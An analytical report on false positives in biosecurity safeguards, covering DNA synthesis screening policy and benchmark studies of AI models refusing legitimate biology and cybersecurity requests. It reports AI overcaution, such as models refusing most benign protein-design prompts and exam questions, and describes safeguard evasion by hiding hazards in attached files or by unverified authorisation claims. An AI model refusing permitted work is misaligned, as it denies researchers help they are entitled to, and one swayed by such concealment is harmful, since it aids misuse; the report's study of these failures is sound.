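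Perfectly accurate software would not eliminate the $14.04 cost, because the company must still find out who the customer is when an order correctly matches a dangerous virus. Nearly all of these customers will be legitimate. Most of the remaining cost therefore comes from the policy rather than from software errors.

For society as a whole, the costs look modest. IFP cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. The benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate must depend heavily on how likely they are without screening. The return also goes to society at large, not to the company that pays for the screening.

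### Why some companies don't screen

SecureDNA's developers put the IGSC's share of global DNA synthesis at about 80%. The share that is properly screened could be higher or lower, since companies outside the consortium may screen and members may do it badly. The figure also doesn't show whether most companies screen, because IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and a few very large ones could account for most of the volume.

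Test orders suggest that there are real gaps in screening. In 2025 a study reported that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP says that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and governments, support the general conclusion. Monrad, Janika and Tessa, who wrote the guide, also had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to their coworking space without being asked any questions. They are not neutral, since *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) presents the guide as their strategy at Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works to extend screening.

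IFP gives several reasons why companies don't screen. They consider the risk small, and history so far supports them. Companies pay for screening, while the public gets the benefit, and misused DNA is hard to trace to its maker without good records. Customer checks also take time, which until recently was enough to deter smaller suppliers. Diggans and Leproust add that building a screening system is expensive, so companies with thin margins or few orders have a strong incentive not to.

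False flags contribute to only some of these costs. Even if its screen never made an error, a company would still have to set up the software, keep the records and check customers, and it would still lose money to a competitor that did none of this. NTI notes that the preamble to the new US policy contains the same complaint, that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

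One way to tell these causes apart, based on the theory discussed earlier, is to check whether companies start screening when a more accurate tool appears. Free tools with few false flags now exist, but IFP still concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage. This is weak evidence against false flags on sequences being the main obstacle, because IFP doesn't compare the number of companies that screened before and after the tools appeared, and customer checks remained expensive for most of that time.

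A German supplier responded to a different incentive. According to the guide, the company said it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants, which required them to buy from a company that screens. The tool presumably raised its costs, but the company would have lost sales without it.

Companies' requests to governments also suggest that they worry about competition. Those that screen have repeatedly called for rules that bind every company, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. If false flags were their main grievance, they would probably lobby for shorter lists or looser thresholds instead. But established companies can also like regulation because it keeps out newcomers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture,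 in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks of current US policy.

### Where worry about false flags loosened the rules

No published record shows a company lowering its standards because its reviewers were tired of false flags. Concern about false positives does appear in the history of the official rules. The US government's first screening guidance, issued in 2010, asked companies to look only for matches of at least 200 nucleotides. Diggans and Leproust describe this threshold as a compromise between safety and the burden on makers of shorter DNA, and they write that proposals for a lower one came with fears of high false positive rates.

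The compromise became less safe as technology changed. By 2019 companies could make huge pools of short DNA pieces and laboratories had cheaper ways to join them, so Diggans and Leproust considered the limit a potential vulnerability. They also thought companies could avoid the feared false flags by having a computer work out which longer sequences the pieces in an order would form, then screening those instead of each piece alone.

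This is the best example in DNA screening of false flags weakening a safeguard, but it is imperfect. Companies would have worried about the burden of screening more orders even if every flag had been correct. Expectations of false flags, rather than experience with them, influenced the debate. Nobody knows whether an attacker has ever used the gap.

The 2024 framework loosened screening in a different and probably harmless way. It let companies list "exempted sequences", which meet the definition of a sequence of concern but pose no known risk, such as a housekeeping gene from a regulated bacterium. A company could still exempt a gene that later proves dangerous.

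### The new rules and the price of a false flag

The 2024 framework was due to reduce the match length from 200 to 50 nucleotides in October 2026, but an executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement. The replacement, the November 2026 policy described earlier, came 15 months late. It keeps the 50-nucleotide limit and phases in its requirements over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, thinks that even this limit leaves a gap for shorter pieces, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science.

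Shorter matches will probably mean more flags, and the policy also makes each flag more serious. Until now, a supplier could settle a false flag with a phone call to the customer. From October 2027, according to NTI, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. The number of reports will depend heavily on what counts as flagged. If a service with SecureDNA's rates screened a million genes a year and reported only denials, the authorities would receive about 4,100 reports. If it reported every alert as well, they would receive about 13,000, nearly all about legitimate scientists. Officials would then struggle to pick out real threats, like a nurse whose monitor keeps giving false alarms.

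NIST can limit this, because it will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. A single well-chosen list would also end disagreements like the one over housekeeping genes. But NIST needs funding for this work, and 王方 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts the money will arrive in time, given how much there is to do. Esvelt expects the policy to give institutions' biosafety officers a huge amount of extra work.

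Federal penalties will make federally funded laboratories much less likely to avoid screening, even if they find the flags annoying. Someone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties don't affect privately funded laboratories. Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November 2026. NTI was urging sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

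Other governments are moving in the same direction. IFP reported in June 2026 that the EU had included screening in its Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory package, that the UK had made mandatory screening a priority, and that New Zealand had introduced legislation. None of these mandates was yet in operation. SecureDNA's developers suggest that some countries have held back to avoid putting their own companies at a disadvantage, so price competition may also affect whether governments require screening. Hopkins thinks US purchasing rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy, as they did with the German supplier.

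### Do customers go elsewhere?

IFP says that as margins shrink, companies that screen lose more business to those that don't. It gives no figures, and it seems to mean customers who leave for a lower price. In the sales records, those customers would look the same as laboratories that switched suppliers after a false flag.

Some customers make DNA in their own laboratories with benchtop synthesisers instead of ordering it from a supplier. SecureDNA's developers say that customers value these machines for protecting trade secrets, so their popularity doesn't show that customers are frustrated with screening. The machines could still become the easiest way to avoid screening. The new US policy requires them to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that this applies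 only to new machines, and the policy merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use.

The policy also creates a conflict between keeping honest customers and stopping attackers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which federally funded laboratories need. But IFP warns against naming the companies that screen, because this tells attackers which ones to avoid. In its threat model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and protection improves quickly only above 50% to 60%, provided that attackers can't easily tell who screens.

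IFP supports the argument with the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison works only as long as the protection stays hidden. A supplier missing from the government's list may still screen orders, so a malicious buyer will face some uncertainty, but much less than a car thief did.

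From October 2027 it should be easier to find out whether false flags drive customers away, because privately funded American laboratories will still be free to choose suppliers outside the list. If price is the reason they leave, they should move to cheaper suppliers whether or not their orders have been flagged. If false flags matter, laboratories that recently had a harmless order delayed should leave more often than similar laboratories that paid the same prices and had no delays. Suppliers already hold the records needed for this comparison.

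## Benchmark tests: AI refusals of legitimate biology

Much of the public evidence on AI refusals comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test prompts that researchers send to many models. This evidence is less direct than a DNA company's records of how its screen treated real orders. In one 2026 test, three leading models refused more than half of the harmless research requests, while most of the others refused almost none. But a model's refusal rate can vary widely between benchmarks, so a single rate is a poor predictor of how often the model will refuse a scientist's requests.

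### How a refusal benchmark works

Researchers write a set of prompts and decide in advance which ones a model should answer. They send each prompt to each model, usually several times because responses vary, and then classify the responses. The set needs both harmless and harmful prompts to show whether a model can tell them apart. A model that answers everything, including requests for help making a weapon, would get full marks if all the prompts were harmless, as would a model that refuses everything if they were all harmful.

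A benchmark that detects refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" can make an over-cautious model look more helpful than it is. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models, 94 of them as refusals. A search for stock phrases found only 53 of the 94, mostly because models often decline in less direct language. Two AI judges each found about 90% of them.

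*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of test to XSTest, which used 250 safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Asking how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, is harmless but contains an alarming word. OR-Bench later tested 32 models on 80,000 prompts and found that those with stronger safeguards tended to refuse more harmless requests. Neither benchmark compared safe and risky versions of the same scientific task.

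### One task, three targets

RefusalBench makes that comparison with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set describes one task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and changes the target:

- In the *benign* version, the target is a human protein.
- In the *borderline* version, it comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority.
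- In the *dual-use* version, it is a toxin, or it comes from an organism that US law regulates especially tightly or that requires the highest level of containment.

If a model answers the first version and refuses the third, the target is probably the reason. The benign and dual-use prompts in the published example also name different design software and ask for slightly different binding strengths, but these differences seem too small to explain large gaps in refusal.

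In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, with the same short instruction to be a helpful research assistant. Two or three AI judges voted on each response, none of them from the company whose model they were judging. The researchers also wrote 15 control prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, because they openly ask for help making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose.

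The paper defines a "strict" refusal in two ways. In the methods section, the term covers direct refusals and responses with no useful content, while in the results tables it covers direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects or answers a narrower question. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, refused 42% of the dual-use prompts under the tables' definition and 31% under the methods section's. The figures below use the tables' definition.

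Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On the benign prompts alone, Kimi refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

### Youden's J

To measure how well a model discriminates, Weidener and colleagues use *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing:

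J = refusal rate for dual-use prompts − refusal rate for benign prompts

If every dual-use prompt is dangerous, J is the model's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses dual-use and benign prompts equally often scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the highest in the test. Kimi refused about twice as many prompts as Grok overall but barely distinguished dual-use prompts from benign ones, so its J is 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038.

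| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J | Control prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
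| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

J weights misses and false refusals equally, which few designers of a biology safeguard would accept. Someone who thinks a miss is a thousand times worse than a false refusal could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6, which refused every dual-use prompt, to Grok, which let 18% through. J also doesn't account for how rare dangerous requests are. If real requests resembled these prompts and ten in a million were dangerous, even Grok would wrongly refuse about 30,000 requests for every eight it rightly refused.

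Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, J fell by 65%. The newer model consistently refused 23 prompts that the older one had answered, and 21 of them were benign. No prompt changed from refused to answered. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, and it is clearly bad for protein designers. But the test couldn't have shown a gain in safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and every control prompt. If Anthropic tightened the safeguard to catch disguised requests, RefusalBench wouldn't measure any benefit.

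The next version, Opus 4.8, refused 57% of the benign prompts, according to the online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Two of the three judges had changed by then, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

### When refusing an antidote counts as success

J rewards a model for refusing dual-use prompts, even though these prompts describe legitimate research, which is how Weidener and colleagues distinguish them from the control prompts. Their published example asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could become an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* contains a very similar request, for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, and classes it as routine because it resembles antivenom research. Refusing both requests would improve a model's score on Weidener and colleagues' benchmark but lower it on *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

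Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether refusals of the borderline and dual-use prompts were justified. They also calculate a second J, using the openly harmful control prompts as the dangerous set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score then rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it refused nearly all the control prompts but answered most of the dual-use prompts at least in part. Grok stays first with 0.970, and Opus 4.7 stays at 0.234.

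If all 141 prompts in the main test are treated as legitimate, the false positive rate is the overall refusal rate. Subtracting it from the control rate gives 0.88 for Gemini, 0.54 for Grok and 0.09 for Opus 4.7. Grok's lead therefore depends on the policy judgement that a model should refuse at least some research on toxins and dangerous pathogens.

A provider may deliberately withhold toxin engineering from users it hasn't verified. Refusing the antidote request would then be an in-scope block.

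### Warnings attached to answers

Some responses are partly a refusal and partly an answer. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench (excluding Llama, an older model included for comparison) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave hedged, partial answers to at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 64%. About a third of the nine models' partial answers mentioned safety or possible misuse.

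A legitimate researcher who gets a useful answer with a warning can read the warning and carry on, much as with a soft stop in hospital software. The warning wouldn't stop an attacker either. How much this matters depends on what the answers contain, which Weidener and colleagues didn't analyse. They note that a partial answer could be anything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless background information.

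### Hazards hidden in files

*BioSecBench-Refusal*, published in July 2026, tests AI agents, which can open files and run software as well as answer questions. A team of 14 specialists wrote 107 tasks, including 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional projects that conceal a hazard. In one fictional project, the user asks for help producing a protein and attaches a file containing its sequence. The agent can find out that the protein is a toxin only by examining the file.

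The researchers tested ten models in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a *harness*, the software that lets the model use files and tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. The true rates may be slightly higher, because about a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted those as not blocked.

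Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. This doesn't show that the safeguards are worse than useless, because the two sets of tasks aren't matched. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the specialists deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks and put the danger in the attached data. A filter that checks only the wording will almost inevitably refuse more of the routine tasks.

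The result therefore doesn't mean that an openly dangerous request is more likely to succeed than a routine one. Seven of the ten models also took the RefusalBench control test, and each refused at least 95% of the test's openly harmful prompts. Refusals of the routine tasks aren't purely errors either, because the researchers don't regard all of these tasks as perfectly safe. They treat the refusals as a measure of strictness and note that academic journals had already published work of this kind.

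More important for safety, many agents failed to notice hazards in the data they received. An attacker who hides a hazard in a file may get further than a scientist who describes her work plainly. This gives scientists a reason to describe their work vaguely, although neither benchmark tested whether they do.

Among the 16 configurations tested, those that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. *BioSecBench-Refusal* attributes both kinds of refusal to the surface wording of the request. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if some models were more cautious about all requests. Half of the configurations use Claude models, so the 16 results are not independent.

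Both research teams build AI tools for biology and have an interest in fewer refusals. Weidener and colleagues, who work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, had encountered refusals in their own work before they designed their test. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers behind BioSecBench-Refusal, describes using AI for bioengineering as a "daily experience" of "frustration". LatchBio also has services to sell to the companies whose models it tests, including the safety audits and user identity checks advertised on its *Latch Biosecurity* page. These interests may have influenced which tasks the teams considered legitimate, though they don't make the counts wrong.

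### Filters and models refuse differently

A refusal can come from the model or from the provider's classifier, which often filters requests before the model starts work. In most BioSecBench-Refusal configurations, filters caused most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

That 4% isn't evidence of good judgement, because nobody knows how the model would have handled the requests that the filter blocked. It might have answered nearly all of them or refused many.

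Claude's refusals in RefusalBench also seem to come from a filter. The judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of them. In a smaller test with 36 of the prompts, Opus 4.7 refused at least 94% whatever its instructions, while Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing none to refusing 87% when instructed to refuse if in doubt.

When one of the alternative instructions said that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of the benign prompts, up from 42%. The increase may be chance, since the smaller test had only 12 benign prompts, but mentioning credentials didn't help. Nobody had checked the claim, so this isn't a test of verified access.

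Claude's refusals also depended on the task. When the target was an ordinary human protein, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. A simple list of dangerous organisms would not produce that difference. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguard responds to how directly someone could use the result, although they can't rule out that other words in the requests triggered the refusals.

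In a second version of BioSecBench-Refusal, the researchers asked agents only to judge whether each task was acceptable. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. The researchers take this as an early sign that reasoning about the biology could improve screening. However, in one configuration GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, compared with about 4% when asked to do them. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different harnesses, but asking for a judgment seems to have increased refusals of legitimate work at least as much as refusals of hazards.

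A provider can change a filter without retraining the model, so a refusal rate can change within weeks. *BioTIER* first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026 and repeated the test on July 2. The model's refusal rate for dangerous biology prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all its refusals now came from a filter, whereas none had before. It still answered almost all the harmless prompts. This is a counterexample to OR-Bench's finding that stronger safeguards come with more over-refusal, although few models had trouble with BioTIER's harmless prompts.

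### The same models on easier questions

Models show much less over-refusal on BioTIER than on RefusalBench. BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the 144. SecureBio, which created the benchmark, calls over-refusal a "minority failure mode" in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

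| Model | Benign prompts refused in RefusalBench | Benign prompts refused in BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, such as how to tell antibodies from a vaccine apart from those left by an infection, while RefusalBench's prompts request detailed plans for designing a protein. Both kinds are legitimate, but a biology student's experience will probably be closer to the BioTIER result and a protein engineer's closer to the RefusalBench one. On BioTIER, the strictest models mostly refused questions bordering on dangerous topics, not general biology.

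Kimi's results are harder to explain this way. It refused 95% of the prompts in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the *dangerous* prompts in BioTIER. The testers may have used different versions of the model or reached it through different services. Kimi's top place in the RefusalBench refusal ranking is somewhat doubtful until someone repeats both tests under the same conditions.

### Results for newer models

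The RefusalBench leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The most detailed test of Fable 5, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), used eight sets of ordinary medical and biological exam questions instead of prompts written to provoke refusals. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none. Fable 5 refused or got wrong 258 questions in that set, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly.

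The refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. But the most extreme result was Fable 5's refusal of 1,115 out of 1,122 cases in a set that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. When the request was reworded more neutrally, Fable 5 answered only 9% of the cases it had refused. In one large group of these cases, nearly all the patients had severe inherited metabolic disorders that appear in childhood, which have no obvious connection to weapons. Because the test contains no harmful prompts, it can't measure how well Fable 5 detects danger, but it is strong evidence of false positives. Okonkwo and colleagues published it before an August update that, according to Anthropic, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

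Sending refused questions to a fallback model can hide these refusals in benchmark scores. None of Fable 5's 1,945 refused questions in the study went to the less capable model that Anthropic describes as a fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the fallback was optional, and the testing company Vals AI switched it on. Fable 5 then scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are correct, but only the second reflects how often a scientist would have to use the weaker model.

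Later versions have had mixed results. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused every long, multi-step task in its test suite and nearly all tasks about developing treatments. Some of these refusals may be intended, since Anthropic was still deliberately withholding Fable 5's help with molecular design in August.

In LatchBio's tests on BioSecBench-Refusal, Grok 4.6 was the only model that both refused more than half of the concealed hazards and completed more than half of the routine tasks. Nearly all its refusals came from the model itself, which helped with neutralising a toxin but declined to redesign one. This supports the idea that a model reasoning about a request's purpose can outperform a filter that checks its wording. Still, a model could pass LatchBio's threshold while missing nearly half of the hazards and refusing nearly half of the routine tasks.

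### From test prompts to real users

A benchmark gives every prompt the same weight, but users ask some kinds of questions more often than others. Suppose a model refuses 60% of protein-design requests and 0.1% of everything else, and one request in 1,000 is about protein design. Its overall refusal rate would be about 0.16%, so most users would hardly notice the safeguard, but a protein engineer would be refused several times a day. The two rates describe different users' experience, and neither would be misleading by itself. Developers would have to combine benchmark results with records of real traffic to estimate both.

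Single-prompt tests can also understate the problem for agents. If an agent has a 3% chance of refusing at each step, a ten-step project has about a 26% chance of stopping before the end, assuming the refusals are independent. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six models refused every task.

A high refusal rate doesn't measure how much refusing legitimate requests harms users either, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns in

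 presenting BioTIER scores for a new model. A student who gets no answer about antibodies can open a textbook, but a laboratory may lose a day's work if a refusal stops its automated project overnight.

Benchmarks also don't record what people do after a refusal, because the testing software moves on to the next prompt. A scientist may rephrase the question, apply for verified access, try another model or drop the idea. The most permissive model in BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave substantive answers to 95% of the prompts that models should refuse, although the researchers didn't check whether those answers were accurate. Both attackers and frustrated scientists can therefore easily switch models, but only records of real use can show how many do.

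## Tests of AI refusals in defensive cybersecurity

People who defend computer systems have to ask AI models about attacks, often in the same words an attacker would use. In the main study of how models treat such requests, three models from 2024 refused about one in eight. Newer Claude models rarely refuse permitted security work when Anthropic tests them without classifiers, but the classifiers still interrupt some of it. No study has measured how much these refusals weaken defences.

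### Why a defender sounds like an attacker

Some malicious programs start themselves again whenever the infected computer restarts, which security specialists call persistence. To remove one, an employee at an affected company has to learn how it does this, and she might ask a chatbot, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and points out that somebody writing such a program might ask a very similar question.

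Other requests differ only in who owns the target. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to use its models to scan their own code, but someone who stole that code could make the same request.

### Refusals at a student competition

Earlier tests of false refusals in security used invented prompts. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test suite, measured a "false refusal rate" on synthetic hacking challenges. Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI instead collected 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

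| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an attack word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
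| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the test prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models came out in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse defenders today.

All the students had a legitimate purpose, but some of the refused prompts may have been requests the screening was meant to block. One published prompt, for instance, was a request for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network.

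The refusal counts are also rough. Software identified refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases. When three of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions by hand, they judged 35% of those responses to be refusals, while the software had labelled 50% that way. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their refusal rates upper bounds.

That may be wrong for the overall rate. The software labelled only 12.2% of all responses as refusals, so the 200 must contain a far higher share of refusals than the full set. The published agreement figures imply that 65% of the responses it labelled as refusals were real refusals, and that about 5% of the rest were refusals it had missed. If those error rates held for the whole set, the corrected total would be 12.3%, almost the same as the original. But the ratio between the refusal rates for prompts with and without attack words would fall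 from 2.7 to about 2.

Even that correction assumes that the software made the same mistakes on every topic, which is doubtful. The phrases it treats as signs of refusal include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware could contain either, so the refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high. The 43.8% rate for system hardening may also be unreliable, because the text doesn't give the number of prompts in each category and the figure could represent just 7 refusals out of 16.

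### Words or meanings

Campbell and colleagues conclude that "offensive vocabulary, not intent, drives refusals", but their own analysis complicates this. They trained statistical models to predict which prompts the AI had refused, and evaluated them by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

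Predicting refusals only from whether a prompt contained attack words or signs of authorisation gave an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. Predicting them from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar for similar texts, gave 0.827. Refused prompts also resembled each other. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt were also refused, compared with 12.3% for a prompt that the models had answered.

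Attack words nearly triple the refusal rate but predict little about which prompts are refused, because few prompts contain them. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one of the 11 words on the researchers' list, and that these prompts account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. The other seven-eighths of the refusals were for prompts with none of the words, so a keyword filter can't explain them.

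Campbell and colleagues accept this and suggest that the models had learned a broad region of "harm-adjacent" requests, which includes much of what defenders need to ask. That is plausible, but embeddings reflect vocabulary as well as meaning. The predictor could still pick out a prompt full of security jargon that isn't on the list of 11 words, so the 0.827 doesn't show whether the models were responding to meaning or to vocabulary.

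The students who used attack words may have been asking for riskier things. The paper describes the prompts without attack words as "semantically equivalent" to those with them, but it doesn't describe any matching. Rewriting each prompt in neutral words and sending it again could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the request. The paper's appendix introduces a test of this kind, but the printed instruction is for the rewriting model to keep the attack vocabulary and remove the signs of authorisation.

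The cause of false refusals affects how hard they are to reduce. If the model is reacting crudely to a few words, a provider could fix this with a modest number of counterexamples. If it has learned that whole areas of defensive work lie close to harm, the provider would need many more examples of legitimate requests and a careful check that the model doesn't also start accepting dangerous ones.

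### When explaining yourself backfires

Surprisingly, models refused more of the prompts that included a sign of authorisation (21.8%) than of those that didn't (11.6%). Weidener and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small biology test, where one Claude model refused more often when told that the user was a credentialed researcher.

About 130 prompts contained a sign of authorisation, which was loosely defined to include terms such as "our network", "competition" and "defender". "Defender" would also match questions about Microsoft's antivirus program of that name. The finding that models refused half of the prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorisation seems to rest on about ten prompts.

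Campbell and colleagues then had a language model remove the signs of authorisation while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about ten refusals. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but the researchers say they rewrote prompts that had been refused. Models don't always answer a prompt the same way twice, so some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try unchanged. Resending the originals would have shown how many. The one published rewrite still mentions a training purpose, so it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of claiming permission.

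By contrast, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs in which four models received an attack task described as authorised testing. No refusal continued after the claim of authorisation was repeated once. The claim clearly didn't lead to lasting refusals, but the study can't show that it helped because there was no comparison group without it. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but it had counted errors from an overloaded server, which automated counting can easily mistake for refusals.

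There are good reasons to discount a claim that nobody can check. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), unsupported claims of authorisation raised the rate at which nine open models approved harmful requests from 16% to 30% on one safety benchmark and from 53% to 74% on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats readiness to accept such claims as a fault, and reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts them more readily than Claude Opus 5.

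A claim of authorisation should raise suspicion only if attackers make it more often than honest users do. Suppose that 20% of attackers and 5% of honest users say they have permission. If ten requests in a million are dangerous overall, about 40 in a million are dangerous among those that include the claim. A provider that refuses requests when the danger rate reaches 20 in a million would then refuse those with the claim and answer the rest. Out of every million requests, it would refuse about 50,000 from honest users to stop two of the ten from attackers.

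Attackers would soon stop claiming to do defensive work, so refusing people who make the claim would no longer block them. Honest users would learn to leave it out too. A student who gets an answer only after deleting "I'm on the blue team" learns to say less about her work, which makes her harder to distinguish from an attacker. Ignoring the claim would at least avoid penalizing users for being open, but she would still need verified access to prove that she is telling the truth.

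### What newer models do

The competition's prompts were all legitimate, so they can't show whether a model refuses malicious requests. FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark, measures both over-refusal and successful attempts to get round safeguards. Anthropic tests Claude Code, its coding agent, on 61 malicious prompts and 61 that its policy permits, such as requests to test a website for weaknesses. It runs each prompt ten times, without the extra classifiers that protect its public models.

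| Model | Permitted prompts assisted | Malicious prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to help with only 1.6% of permitted prompts, and its Youden's J was about 0.89. The prompts are Anthropic's own and differ from the students', so the drop from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19.5% isn't a measured improvement, though a large improvement seems likely.

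The table suggests a trade-off, since Opus 5 was the most helpful but refused the fewest malicious prompts. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, although that result covers all topics, not just security.

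Most people who use Fable 5.1 do so with classifiers in place. One system screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model helps decide what to block. Anthropic tested these safeguards on purely defensive coding sessions sampled from the traffic of two older models. The safeguards blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

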